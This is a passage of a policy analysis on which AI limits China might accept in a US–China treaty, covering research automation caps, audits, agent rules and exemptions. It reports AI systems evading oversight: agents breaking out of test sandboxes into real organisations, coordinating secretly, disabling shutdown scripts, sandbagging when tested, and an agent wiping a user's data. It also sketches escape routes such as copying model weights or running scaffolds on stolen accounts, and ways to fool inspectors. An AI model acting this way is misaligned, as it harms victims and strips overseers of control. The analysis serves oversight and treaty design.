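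Almost all participants favoured more transparency, although only five clearly said they preferred it to fixed thresholds. Seventeen expected developers or governments to increasingly keep the most capable coding and research systems for internal use, where outsiders would learn little about them without a disclosure rule.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chosen partly through personal contacts, so these views don't represent the field as a whole. They used Claude to sort the answers for their charts, and they counted only five companies as frontier developers, none of them Chinese.

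### Approval, compute ceilings and delays

The simplest limit on automated research would require a person to approve each new training run. At a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, scientists called for a similar limit, saying that AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance. The approval rule would add little work for a hospital or carmaker, since somebody there already decides whether to pay for a training run.

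The signature requirement would hardly affect frontier laboratories either. At AL4 a person approves the AI's output by definition, so everything in Anthropic's 26% would comply. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, fears that people will lose track of what is happening and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who is reluctant to overrule software that has labelled a defendant "high-risk". In Burtsev's model, requiring a signature would slightly lengthen the development cycle, but it would reduce R only if signers sometimes refused.

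A ceiling on compute for automated experiments would be stricter. It would have to cover all of a developer's automated experiments combined, because individual experiments can be tiny. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than roughly 10²¹ FLOP. A developer with 1,000 H100s at 50% utilization could run about 1,300 experiments of that size every month.

If the ceiling were the same number of FLOP for every developer, it would restrict American companies before Chinese ones, which have fewer chips. How much it would slow research depends on how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that an attempt to measure this was inconclusive. A ceiling would leave thousands of AI agents waiting for chips if they substitute poorly, but if they substitute well, they could work around it by running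 fewer experiments and reasoning more about each one. Inspectors would also have to decide which experiments counted as automated, and almost all of them might count at a company where AI collaborates on 90% of the work.

Bodkin and colleagues also mention a 2026 proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a mandatory delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research. This would suit an applications-focused state rather well, because its factories could use the model on the day of release, while the developer would have to wait, say, six months before using it to develop a successor. The delay would directly lengthen Burtsev's development cycle. A company already relying on older models for its research would lose little. But a developer could easily break the rule inside its own data centre, and inspectors could catch it only by monitoring what its agents were working on.

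### Comprehension audits and disclosure

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people who approve AI's work understand it. An independent auditor chooses a contribution, such as a change to a training recipe, and studies the code and records. The auditor then calls in the responsible staff at short notice for an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one person must be able to adequately explain each important part of the design, the software and the decisions behind them. Nobody has to explain why the finished neural network behaves as it does, because the whole industry has trouble explaining that.

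If the staff fail, the developer must pause the release or internal use of any system that depends on their contribution until they have supplied what was missing. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, and the auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

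1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. A small programme could therefore detect a general loss of understanding but would probably miss an isolated gap.

There are signs that people are paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined code changes at 224 organisations that publish AI software. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers may have become more selective, and companies that keep their code secret may work differently. But the amount of code that regular contributors submitted had nearly tripled, so it would be surprising if people understood all of it as well as before.

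In Burtsev's model, audits could lower χ by preventing AI's contributions from reaching the next model faster than people can understand them. They might therefore weaken the loop as well as slow it, which a signature would not do. Their main weakness is that no frontier laboratory has tried them. Auditors would need as much expertise as the staff they question, and few people outside the laboratories have it. A company could also hide a project from auditors, although Bodkin and colleagues expect the large amounts of compute to reveal it.

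The audits would apply only to frontier developers, so they would place no burden on most users of AI in China. The difficulty for Beijing would be the auditors' nationality. Foreign auditors would learn how DeepSeek designs its models and why, including ideas that it had tried and abandoned. Chinese auditors would keep those secrets in China, but Washington would have little reason to trust their grades.

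Disclosure is the least burdensome rule. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic published its automation figure alongside three measurements of the pace of AI development, and that it wants other laboratories to do the same. Cunningham and his co-authors ask for figures on how fast each laboratory's algorithmic efficiency is growing, how it divides research spending between staff, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With these numbers, governments could estimate whether the loop was approaching its threshold.

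Publishing them would not slow anyone down, but it would show each country how far ahead of or behind its rival it was, so Beijing might want both sides to publish at once and by the same method. Disclosure would be most useful as a trigger for stricter rules that the two governments had already agreed on, because they could hardly negotiate new ones during a rapid acceleration.

### How inspectors would police research

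Enforcing a topic ban would mean watching people as well as computers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could matter to frontier development, although the count could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom it includes. Scher also informally estimates that prohibition alone would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most scientists don't want to go to prison and investors would leave.

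Scher lists 28 ways to detect or prevent violations by the rest. For secret projects, the most promising are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI, possibly with asylum for informants and their families, but China seems unlikely to agree to help its own scientists defect. Another possibility is short-notice inspection on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand access to a site in another member state, though none has ever done so.

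Scher prefers automated checks for laboratories that have declared themselves. An AI reviewer could read a company's code and experiment logs and tell inspectors only whether they contained banned research. This would expose much less than letting foreign engineers read the code. But each government would have to trust the reviewer, and a Chinese laboratory would be nervous about giving its code to an American model, as would an American laboratory about giving its code to a Chinese one. The laboratory might also find ways to fool the reviewer.

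Automation would eventually make secret research easier. At present a violator needs both chips and rare experts, who could reveal the work. Once AI systems can do most of the research, the chips will be enough, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster as small as eight H100s. A topic ban would therefore be much easier to police if states had first adopted a limit on automated research that kept such systems from being built.

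Scher mentions one rule that might do this. It would limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The code limit would be expensive for industry. A model trained on 12.8 trillion tokens could include only 640 billion tokens of code and would probably program poorly. Companies could keep their existing coding agents but would struggle to get better ones.

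Scher also warns that governments could use these tools, which include interviews, lie detectors and software that monitors employees' devices, for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. An authoritarian government would find some of the tools useful at home, so Beijing might object more to foreigners taking part in the surveillance than to the surveillance itself.

### What the two terms would cost China

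A limit on automated AI research would barely affect most Chinese users of AI. A steelworks needs agents that can schedule a furnace, and it has no reason to let them invent new training methods. The science programme in AI Plus would also be mostly unaffected, provided the limit covers only research into AI itself, because agents could still look for drugs and alloys.

Coding agents are the difficult case because the agent that repairs a bank's payment system can also run machine-learning experiments. One participant in Field and colleagues' survey thought that a model that was really good at coding would need only a little more work to be very good at AI research. Limiting what models can do would therefore deprive the bank of good coding agents. Limiting what people use them for would let the bank keep its agents, but enforcing the limit would require monitoring the agents' work. Scher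 thinks that AI companies, many of which already screen requests for prohibited uses, could screen for AI research too without much trouble. Proving to a foreign inspector that they screened everything would be far harder.

A topic ban would harm China much more, because efficiency research partly makes up for its shortage of chips. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which roughly matches V4-Pro, needs about a third of the compute per token, so the same chips could produce roughly three times as many answers. A ban that prevented one more improvement of that size would mean China needed three times as many chips to provide the same service. The United States would lose the improvement too, but it has more chips to compensate.

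Unfortunately, efficiency research also weakens a compute cap. A design that lets a hospital serve more patients per chip usually lets a laboratory train a better model with the same number of FLOP. More efficient inference would also allow more AI agents to work on AI research at once. Exempting all efficiency research would leave open the main way around the cap, but Beijing has good reason to refuse a complete ban, which would hold back its AI applications.

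### Between tuning a product and improving the methods

A line between applied and general research based on the researcher's purpose would fail. Google's researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for machine translation, which is clearly an application. A company that wanted to continue general research could always name a product that would benefit from it.

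A treaty might work better if it separated improvements that have a natural limit from those that don't. Cunningham and his co-authors point out that if low-level software uses a chip at 50% efficiency, better software can at most double its output. New model designs have no such obvious limit. A treaty could therefore permit any work that makes existing models run faster on existing chips, but ban research into new designs and training methods. Chinese cloud companies would keep a useful source of savings, and inspectors would have the fairly clear task of checking whether the model itself had changed. But China would lose gains like those of V4.1-Flash, which came from a different model.

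A third way to draw the line would be to control which methods people use in large training runs, not what they study. The draft treaty already limits runs above 10²² FLOP to approved methods, and Scher rates reviews of training code among the most valuable checks. A hospital that adapted a model with an approved method would comply. DeepSeek could invent a better design and test it on small models, but could not use it in a large run until the treaty's technical body approved it.

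Under this rule, inspectors would need to monitor only large clusters, which they would already be doing because of the cap, rather than every researcher. Practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers without access to big runs would struggle to tell which of their methods were any good. But they would accumulate untried methods. If the treaty collapsed, laboratories could test them all within months and very quickly recover some of the lost progress. A state with a large secret data centre could start testing them sooner.

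The list would also have to deal with methods that help both hospitals and frontier laboratories. Negotiators could admit such a method and lower the compute cap in proportion to the training compute it saves. If a new design halved the compute needed for training and for inference, a cap of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 10²⁵. The largest permitted run would still produce a model about as capable as before, while hospitals and factories would pay half as much for each answer. China would keep most of what it wants from efficiency research. But the technical body would have to measure the saving at full scale, because some methods help large models more than small ones. It would have to run these large experiments itself, so Washington and Beijing would jointly own a laboratory that tests new ways to train frontier models.

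## Limits on autonomous agents

Limits on autonomous agents affect an applications-focused state much more directly than compute caps or research rules do, because they restrict what people let AI systems do rather than how those systems get better. A washing-machine manufacturer may never train a large model or invent a training method, but it might well want an agent to do its purchasing.

### What a broad limit would cost

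Since the State Council included agents in the AI Plus targets, Chinese authorities have made more detailed plans for using them. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued a policy on agents with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The policy lists 19 areas of use, with examples such as scheduling production, detecting credit risk, preparing court documents, managing public tenders and dispatching electric power. China's policy on AI in manufacturing also stresses agents, in industries from aerospace to pharmaceuticals, according to the introduction to *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

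Local governments have followed the national government. Chongqing's city government (2026) repeats the national adoption target for 2030 in its five-year AI plan. Shanghai's government procurement website lists a tender worth up to 66 million yuan for agents to help city officials.

A broad limit might require a person to check every agent once an hour. If each check took five minutes, a company with 200 agents running day and night would need 400 hours of checking a day, or 50 eight-hour shifts. Many of those agents would no longer be worth running. Beijing would probably also object on industrial grounds. It blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a maker of general-purpose agents, just over two weeks before it issued the May policy. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes the block as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically sensitive.

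### The parts of autonomy

A single rule for all agents would also treat very different systems alike. Google DeepMind researchers made this point in *Nature* in August, according to Xueshu Toutiao's *Google DeepMind Team in Nature* (2026). One agent can only place stones on a simulated board, while another can make payments and operate machinery. The researchers suggest describing each agent by its autonomy, effectiveness, goal complexity and range of tasks. These categories are sensible, but an inspector would struggle to measure most of them.

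Singapore's framework for agents is closer to something a rule could use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026) explains that the framework separates the tools and systems an agent can reach from the instructions and human oversight that govern it, and that operators should consider whether the agent's actions are reversible. Negotiators could divide autonomy further, into five parts that can each have a separate limit.

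The washing-machine factory can serve as a test case. Its purchasing agent watches stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, places 500 orders a day and pays when the goods arrive. (This and the other figures for the factory are invented.)

| Part of autonomy | What a rule could limit | What the purchasing agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Length of unsupervised work | Hours or actions between human checks | To run day and night for months |
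| Permissions | Files, programs and accounts it can use | Stock records, email, supplier websites |
| Spending and signing | Money per order and per day; types of contract | Authority to place routine orders |
| Self-copying | Copies on computers or accounts that nobody assigned to it | None |
| Critical systems | Control of power, water, transport and similar services | None |

The length of time an agent works unsupervised is a poor basis for limits because it is only weakly related to danger. The purchasing agent could work alone for a year and at worst order too many motors, while an agent with hacking tools could do serious damage in an afternoon.

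Permissions are a better guide, especially when considered together. An agent that can read the factory's prices is harmless enough, and so is one that can send email, but an agent that can do both could send the prices to a competitor. The usual remedy, least privilege, gives an agent only the access its task requires, and only until the task ends. Most factories would benefit from this anyway, but a treaty could hardly enforce it, because inspectors would have to examine millions of agents' accounts.

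### Where the 2026 incidents began

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and they were supposed to be isolated. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own August report, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

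At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox, or sealed-off test environment, of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

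All three incidents happened during testing, before or apart from any commercial use. Even a strict rule would not have applied to them if it covered only deployed products.

Deployed agents also go wrong, but the known damage has often been more ordinary. At a Chinese computing conference in October, Tsinghua University professor Xu Ke described how his student had told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data, as Li (2026) reports in *As AI Agents Grow More Autonomous, How Can They Stay Within Safe Limits?*. The case partly resembles a laboratory test because the student was using the agent for security research, but it happened on a user's machine, where a rule for AI developers would not have applied.

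These few cases may make laboratories seem a larger source of danger than they are. A developer that watches its tests closely will notice more incidents than a factory that does not watch its purchasing agent, and a company that discovers an embarrassing failure may not disclose it. Still, there are good reasons to expect the worst incidents to begin in testing. Developers have their most capable models before anyone else does, may not yet have added all the safeguards, and deliberately ask some of those models to attack things.

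### Human approval for high-stakes actions

The May policy divides an agent's decisions into three groups: those only the user can make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make alone. The three agencies have yet to say which decisions belong in which group. A Chinese legal commentary, Mondaq's *Risk Prevention and Compliance for AI Agents under the New Rules*, suggests how companies might sort them. It sets out four levels of risk and puts automatic payments and contract commitments in the highest. For irreversible actions, it recommends prior approval, a check by two people, or having a person carry out the action.

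If clerks at the factory had to approve all 500 daily orders at five minutes each, the work would take about 42 hours a day, enough to occupy more than five clerks. If only orders above 50,000 yuan needed approval and there were 25 of those, one clerk could finish in about two hours. But the agent could then place the other 475 orders at just under 50,000 yuan each and spend almost 24 million yuan a day without approval. The factory would also need a ceiling on total daily spending.

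Approval also depends on the clerk paying attention. The commentary warns that staff may click "confirm" mechanically, which is more likely after hundreds of orders. Mondaq's companion article on the same rules describes how a fraudster could use a forged invoice to make a finance assistant recommend an urgent payment, which a manager then approves because the explanation sounds convincing. The manager could avoid this by calling the supplier, but that would add to the two hours of checking.

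Requiring a clerk to approve an agent's next step is a reasonable burden for a factory because it helps avoid expensive mistakes, but it would do much less to reduce catastrophic risk. An agent that has escaped from a laboratory won't ask for approval, and an operator who wants to cause harm can approve the action or remove the approval step.

### A ban on self-copying

The purchasing agent has no reason to copy itself onto computers outside the factory, so a ban on doing so would barely affect its owner. The ban would need careful wording, because software companies routinely start extra copies of a program when demand rises, and the agent might start 40 helpers to ask 40 suppliers for quotes at once. A workable ban would allow both and forbid copies only on computers or accounts that the operator has not assigned to the agent.

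A speaker at the October conference proposed similar limits, according to Li. Under this proposal, an AI system could use resources but not acquire more by itself, and could use tools but not widen its own permissions. It could also plan its work and improve itself, but not rewrite its ultimate goals or approve its own upgrades. The proposal was not government policy, but it is close to what scientists at the 2024 Beijing meeting had asked for.

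The ban on self-copying could prevent a great deal of harm, because an agent with copies in many places is very hard to shut down. It has to apply to people, since nobody can punish an agent. Developers would have to test whether their agents can copy themselves and then block the routes the agents could use. One route is to send out the model's parameters. A compressed Kimi K3 is 1,400 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send in about three hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 13 days, and somebody might notice it in that time.

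Many agents could escape without taking their parameters with them. The program that directs an agent, with its instructions and notes, can be a very small file, and an escaped copy could run on an open-weight model it downloaded or a commercial model it reached through a stolen account. Cloud companies and model providers would therefore have to look for such copies among their customers. That work would fall on a few dozen large companies rather than on factories, so it would remain fairly cheap for an applications-focused state.

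### Registration and identification

Registration might even save the factory money. In June 2026 China introduced its first national guideline on connections between agents, which gives them "digital ID cards". Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, reports that the guideline aims to cut costs, improve security and encourage companies to adopt agents. A supplier receiving an order could check which factory the agent represented and how much it was authorized to spend. If the agent ordered 10,000 motors by mistake, the two companies would have less to dispute. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of China's public security ministry, also said at the October conference that there has to be a way to find the person or company behind an agent, because the agent can't bear legal responsibility.

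Identification might also make it possible to disable an agent from outside. If the factory withdrew the agent's credentials, suppliers could refuse its orders even while the program was still running.

Identification would hold back an escaped agent only if most important computer systems refused all unidentified agents. OpenAI took days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and a visible identity would have shortened that, but an agent that is breaking into a company is unlikely to identify itself. Even if systems refused unidentified agents, an agent might get past the check by posing as a person or an ordinary program.

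An international register would pose a far greater risk to China than a domestic one. The May policy envisages registration platforms with information on each agent's developer, connections and compliance certificates. American officials with access to those platforms could learn which ministries and manufacturers depended on which agents, and so where an attack would do the most damage. It would be safer for each country to keep its own register and answer questions about a particular agent after an incident.

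### Exclusion from critical infrastructure

A rule that kept agents out of power, water and transport systems would not affect the washing-machine factory. A power company could still use the same purchasing agent to buy transformers, provided the agent had no access to the system that controls them.

The Chinese government, though, would give up a lot under this rule. The May policy calls for agents in power dispatch, grid maintenance, emergency traffic control and the operation of urban infrastructure, and complete exclusion would rule out all of these uses. The rule would also need a careful definition of an agent, because power grids have long relied on automatic equipment that disconnects a faulty line faster than any person could.

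A narrower version would let agents monitor equipment and recommend actions but leave the final command to a person. This would probably keep most of the economic value, since finding a failing transformer early is worth a lot even if an engineer has to order the repair.

Either version would protect the grid only from agents that its own operator had let in. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Neither version would address that threat, because an attacker using such a model would not have the operator's permission.

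### Containment in training and testing

A containment rule would apply to developers while they train or test agents with dangerous skills. It could require them to:

- cut the test environment off from the internet, or send all traffic through one monitored gateway
- use dummy accounts and passwords that open nothing real
- have someone outside the project check the setup before each run
- keep a separate monitoring system with the power to stop the run
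- report any escape to the victim and to both governments within a day.

The outside check could have caught Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations. The monitoring system matters more for a case like OpenAI's, because a company can't report an escape within a day if it takes a week to notice. The reporting duty would also give the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing a defined purpose. But Kimi K3 got around a sandbox run by a government institute that specialises in such tests, so such a rule would make escapes rarer but wouldn't prevent them all.

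The rule would barely affect the factory, but it could cover the company that sells the factory its purchasing agent. That company might train the agent in a simulated market with imaginary suppliers, which poses little danger. The rule could exclude such work by applying only to runs in which a model receives hacking tools, or to models above a tested level of hacking ability. It should not apply only to a list of well-known laboratories, because anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3 and train it to attack computers.

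Developers would bear nearly all the burden. Training an agent on the live internet teaches it to cope with real websites, and an imitation of it is expensive to build and never quite the same. The burden would be as heavy for Chinese laboratories as for American ones. But inspectors would mostly need to examine the networks and monitoring around the model and could leave the training code alone, so the rule would expose fewer secrets than the draft treaty's inspections of training runs.

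The five rules compare as follows, with the factory's costs in the second column.

| Rule | Added work for the factory | Effect on a faulty or deceived agent | Effect on an agent that escapes a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | About two hours a day | Limits the loss | None |
| Ban on self-copying | Almost none | Small | Slows its spread if cloud companies help |
| Registration | Some paperwork, perhaps with a saving | Shows who is liable | Small |
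| Exclusion from infrastructure | None | Protects the grid from its own agents | None |
| Containment | None | None | Makes the escape less likely |

Containment and the ban on self-copying offer an applications-focused state the best value. They cost industry very little, and they are the only two rules here that much affect the risk of losing control of an agent. Human approval and registration are also worth having, but mainly because they help catch errors and misconduct, as an ordinary company audit does. A government can adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

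None of the five would do much about a state or criminal group that deliberately used agents to attack others. A rule against building agents with strong hacking skills would do more, but defenders use those skills too. Hugging Face analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

### What Beijing already asks of agents at home

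Chinese officials were writing about loss of control over AI well before the July attack. In September 2024, a national standards committee drew up the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework warned that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

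The latest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, came out on 14 September 2026 and cites reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. It also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack a computer system. According to OhmyNews' *China's Chilling Warning on AI Risk*, an appendix on agents calls for unique identities, least privilege and human approval of high-risk operations, and for operators to withdraw an agent's credentials when they retire it.

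The framework is guidance, not law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (*AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again*, 2026). The May policy goes a little further. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to require filing, testing and recalls, while office and entertainment agents are mostly subject to self-assessment. China has also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says would be the world's first, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

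Beijing has already accepted human approval and identification requirements for AI agents in principle, so it should have little objection to the same rules in an agreement, as long as it enforces them itself. It has been less specific about laboratories. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems, which a containment rule would address. But China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, and its most concrete measures so far concern products.

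Geopolitechs offers a partial explanation, which is that many Chinese experts think American fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, and that people can keep control with compute quotas, limits on spending and access, and an off switch. This position was defensible in May and still holds for the purchasing agent. It is harder to defend for laboratories after July, when agents gained access that nobody had given them. The standards committee's own example of a disabled shutdown script also counts against it.

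Domestic rules are also weaker evidence than they seem of what Beijing would sign. A government can relax its own rules, exempt its own ministries or delay enforcement, and it would lose some of that freedom under a treaty. The framework calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks, but the same paragraph lists promoting innovation as the first priority.

### The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions

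Trump and Xi are said to have agreed on only one limit on AI autonomy, which concerns war. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne quotes him as saying, in a single sentence, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule is wider and would cover software that reorders fuel for an air base, whereas the second would cover only large operations. Bessent used the second version when he repeated the point.

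Trump said the same day that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would not accept any that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only Xi's general call for human control of AI and does not mention military decisions.

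TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. They have not defined a major action or said how much a person must do to count as involved. Centrum.cz's *An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. It is unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would qualify. The July attack certainly would not have, since no armed force took part.

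The understanding places no burden on Chinese industry, but it would constrain the People's Liberation Army, which has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Liao told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendation. The American armed forces face the same temptation. In September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

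Biden and Xi's 2024 Lima statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons was narrower but much clearer, because the decision to use a nuclear weapon is a single act that everyone can recognise. A major military operation involves thousands of decisions, from choosing targets to jamming radar. An officer could approve a machine's entire plan in a minute, and both governments could say that a human had been involved.

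## Exemptions for applications

Any of these limits could exempt a named use or kind of system. A state focused on applications would probably ask for such exemptions. Beijing, for example, might accept strict limits on frontier development if they exempted AI used in factories and hospitals. But an exemption for hospital assistants may also let a laboratory train a frontier model by calling it a hospital assistant.

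An exemption only matters where a limit would otherwise apply. A hospital that runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't need an exemption from a training cap, because the cap doesn't cover running a model. A carmaker would need one to train a driving model above the cap. A robot maker would also need one if its post-training exceeded the lower limit that MIRI's draft treaty sets for post-training.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already has exemptions for both training and research. Its technical body could grant training exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else its Director-General deems safe. An exemption could permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The research ban does not cover work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation,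 as long as that work does not advance "general cognitive capabilities" towards superintelligence.

Negotiators could base an exemption on a list of uses, the narrowness of the model, the training methods or the developer's declared purpose.

### Listed uses

Suppose a treaty exempted driving and medicine by name. For a driving model, an inspector could check that the training data came from cars' cameras and sensors, and that the finished model produced steering and braking commands. The developer may also have a good reason to train on some text, since a car has to read road signs and understand its passengers.

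An exemption that lets a fixed share of the training data be text could allow too much of it. A carmaker that trained a model with 10 billion active parameters on 83 trillion pieces of data would use about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the draft's cap. If 10% of the data could be text, the carmaker could include 8.3 trillion tokens of it, more than half of what DeepSeek used to train V3. A better rule would exempt only the compute used on driving data and count the compute used on text and code towards the ordinary cap. The carmaker could then use as much text as any other developer. It might still cheat, for instance by having a stronger model write long commentaries on each traffic scene and storing them as driving data, so inspectors would have to read samples.

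Medical applications are much harder to check. A hospital assistant has to read referral letters, understand patients' descriptions of their symptoms and search the research literature, so its developer can honestly claim to need trillions of tokens of ordinary text. If clinical records made up 1% of the training data, the other 99% would still produce a general model. An inspector checking the customer list would find real hospitals. As a backstop, the draft lets the technical body pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities, but this relies on good tests.

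A list would also leave out much of AI Plus. The washing-machine factory's purchasing agent, for example, would not fall under cars or medical devices. The technical body could add manufacturing to the list, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so a Chinese ministry would need American consent for every new sector.

### Narrow models

An exemption for narrow models would apply in every sector to models that can do only one job or a few related ones. Scher and colleagues lean this way when they concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not include spellcheckers or image recognition. An inspector would check narrowness by giving the model tasks outside its declared job. This takes a few minutes with a weather model, because it can't accept a written question.

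Language models are harder to exempt, because a developer can make a general model look narrow. It could train the model to refuse everything except questions about insurance claims, then undo that training after the inspector has left. A model may also deliberately perform worse when it detects a test, so even an honest developer might present a misleading result.

Inspectors could run a stronger check by briefly training a copy of the model on something outside its application, such as programming. A narrow model should learn slowly, while a general model disguised as a narrow one should recover its old skills almost at once. But the developer would have to let inspectors train the model on its own machines or give them a copy of the model, which is its most valuable asset.

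Narrowness is a better basis for an exemption than sector because it depends on what the model can do. But a narrow model can still be dangerous, as one that only designs viruses would be. A company that builds its product on a general model also can't use the exemption, even if the product is mundane.

### Approved methods

The draft lists approved methods for training runs above 10²² FLOP. This list works as an exemption for companies that are content with existing techniques, because an inspector can check their training code against it and let them proceed if the run is below the cap.

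The list would cover more than model designs. Scher and colleagues define methods to include how the developer selects data, generates artificial data, splits text into tokens and adjusts the parameters during training, but not prompting (changing the instructions given to a finished model). Because data selection counts as a method, a hospital group that invented a better way to filter clinical notes for a large training run might have to wait for approval, although inspectors could accept a set of small changes in advance.

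The list does not separate applications from general-purpose projects. Every method DeepSeek needed to build V4-Pro already exists, and negotiators would presumably approve most of them. A laboratory could use approved methods to train a general-purpose model as large as the cap allowed.

### Declared purpose

An exemption would burden companies least if they only had to state what their model is for. An inspector would check that statement against the company's contracts, staff, customers and budget. A laboratory with ambitions beyond applications would pass easily, because it has real customers too. Alibaba, for example, could show inspectors thousands of genuine business contracts.

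Under Scher and colleagues' definitions, development that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a developer can't defend a training run by claiming harmless intentions. For research, they would let the United States and China place auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted work. These organisations would surely include DeepSeek, and perhaps the research arm of a large carmaker.

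The table shows which projects could claim each exemption from a limit on training or post-training, assuming that every developer uses approved methods.

| Project | Listed use (driving, medicine) | Narrow model | Approved methods | Declared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld-inspection model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driving model | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital assistant adapted from a general model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
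| Purchasing agent adapted from a general model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New general model, sold to hospitals | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A treaty should not exempt the general model in the last row. Only the narrowness rule reliably excludes it, and that rule also excludes the hospital assistant and the purchasing agent.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes a different line in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would bar systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence until developers can guarantee that they are secure. People could build everything else, which he calls "Tool AI".

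Aguirre's safest examples have only one of the three properties. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent, a small language model is general but weak and passive, and DeepMind's AlphaGo excelled only at Go. Systems with two properties are more useful but riskier, and he expects managing them to take major effort. He thinks humanity would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at two, because researchers with powerful tools could still make most of the advances people hope for from AI, though more slowly.

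This would suit an applications-focused state better than a narrowness rule would. A hospital assistant built on V4-Pro is general and fairly intelligent, but if it only answers doctors' questions, it has little autonomy, so the hospital could keep it.

The purchasing agent is a less clear case. It works alone for months, and the model inside it can write poetry and computer programs as well as orders for motors. If inspectors judged the model, the agent would nearly have all three properties. They could call it narrow if they judged the whole system, whose permissions only let it buy parts. A general coding agent would probably fail either test once it was capable enough, although industry badly wants such agents.

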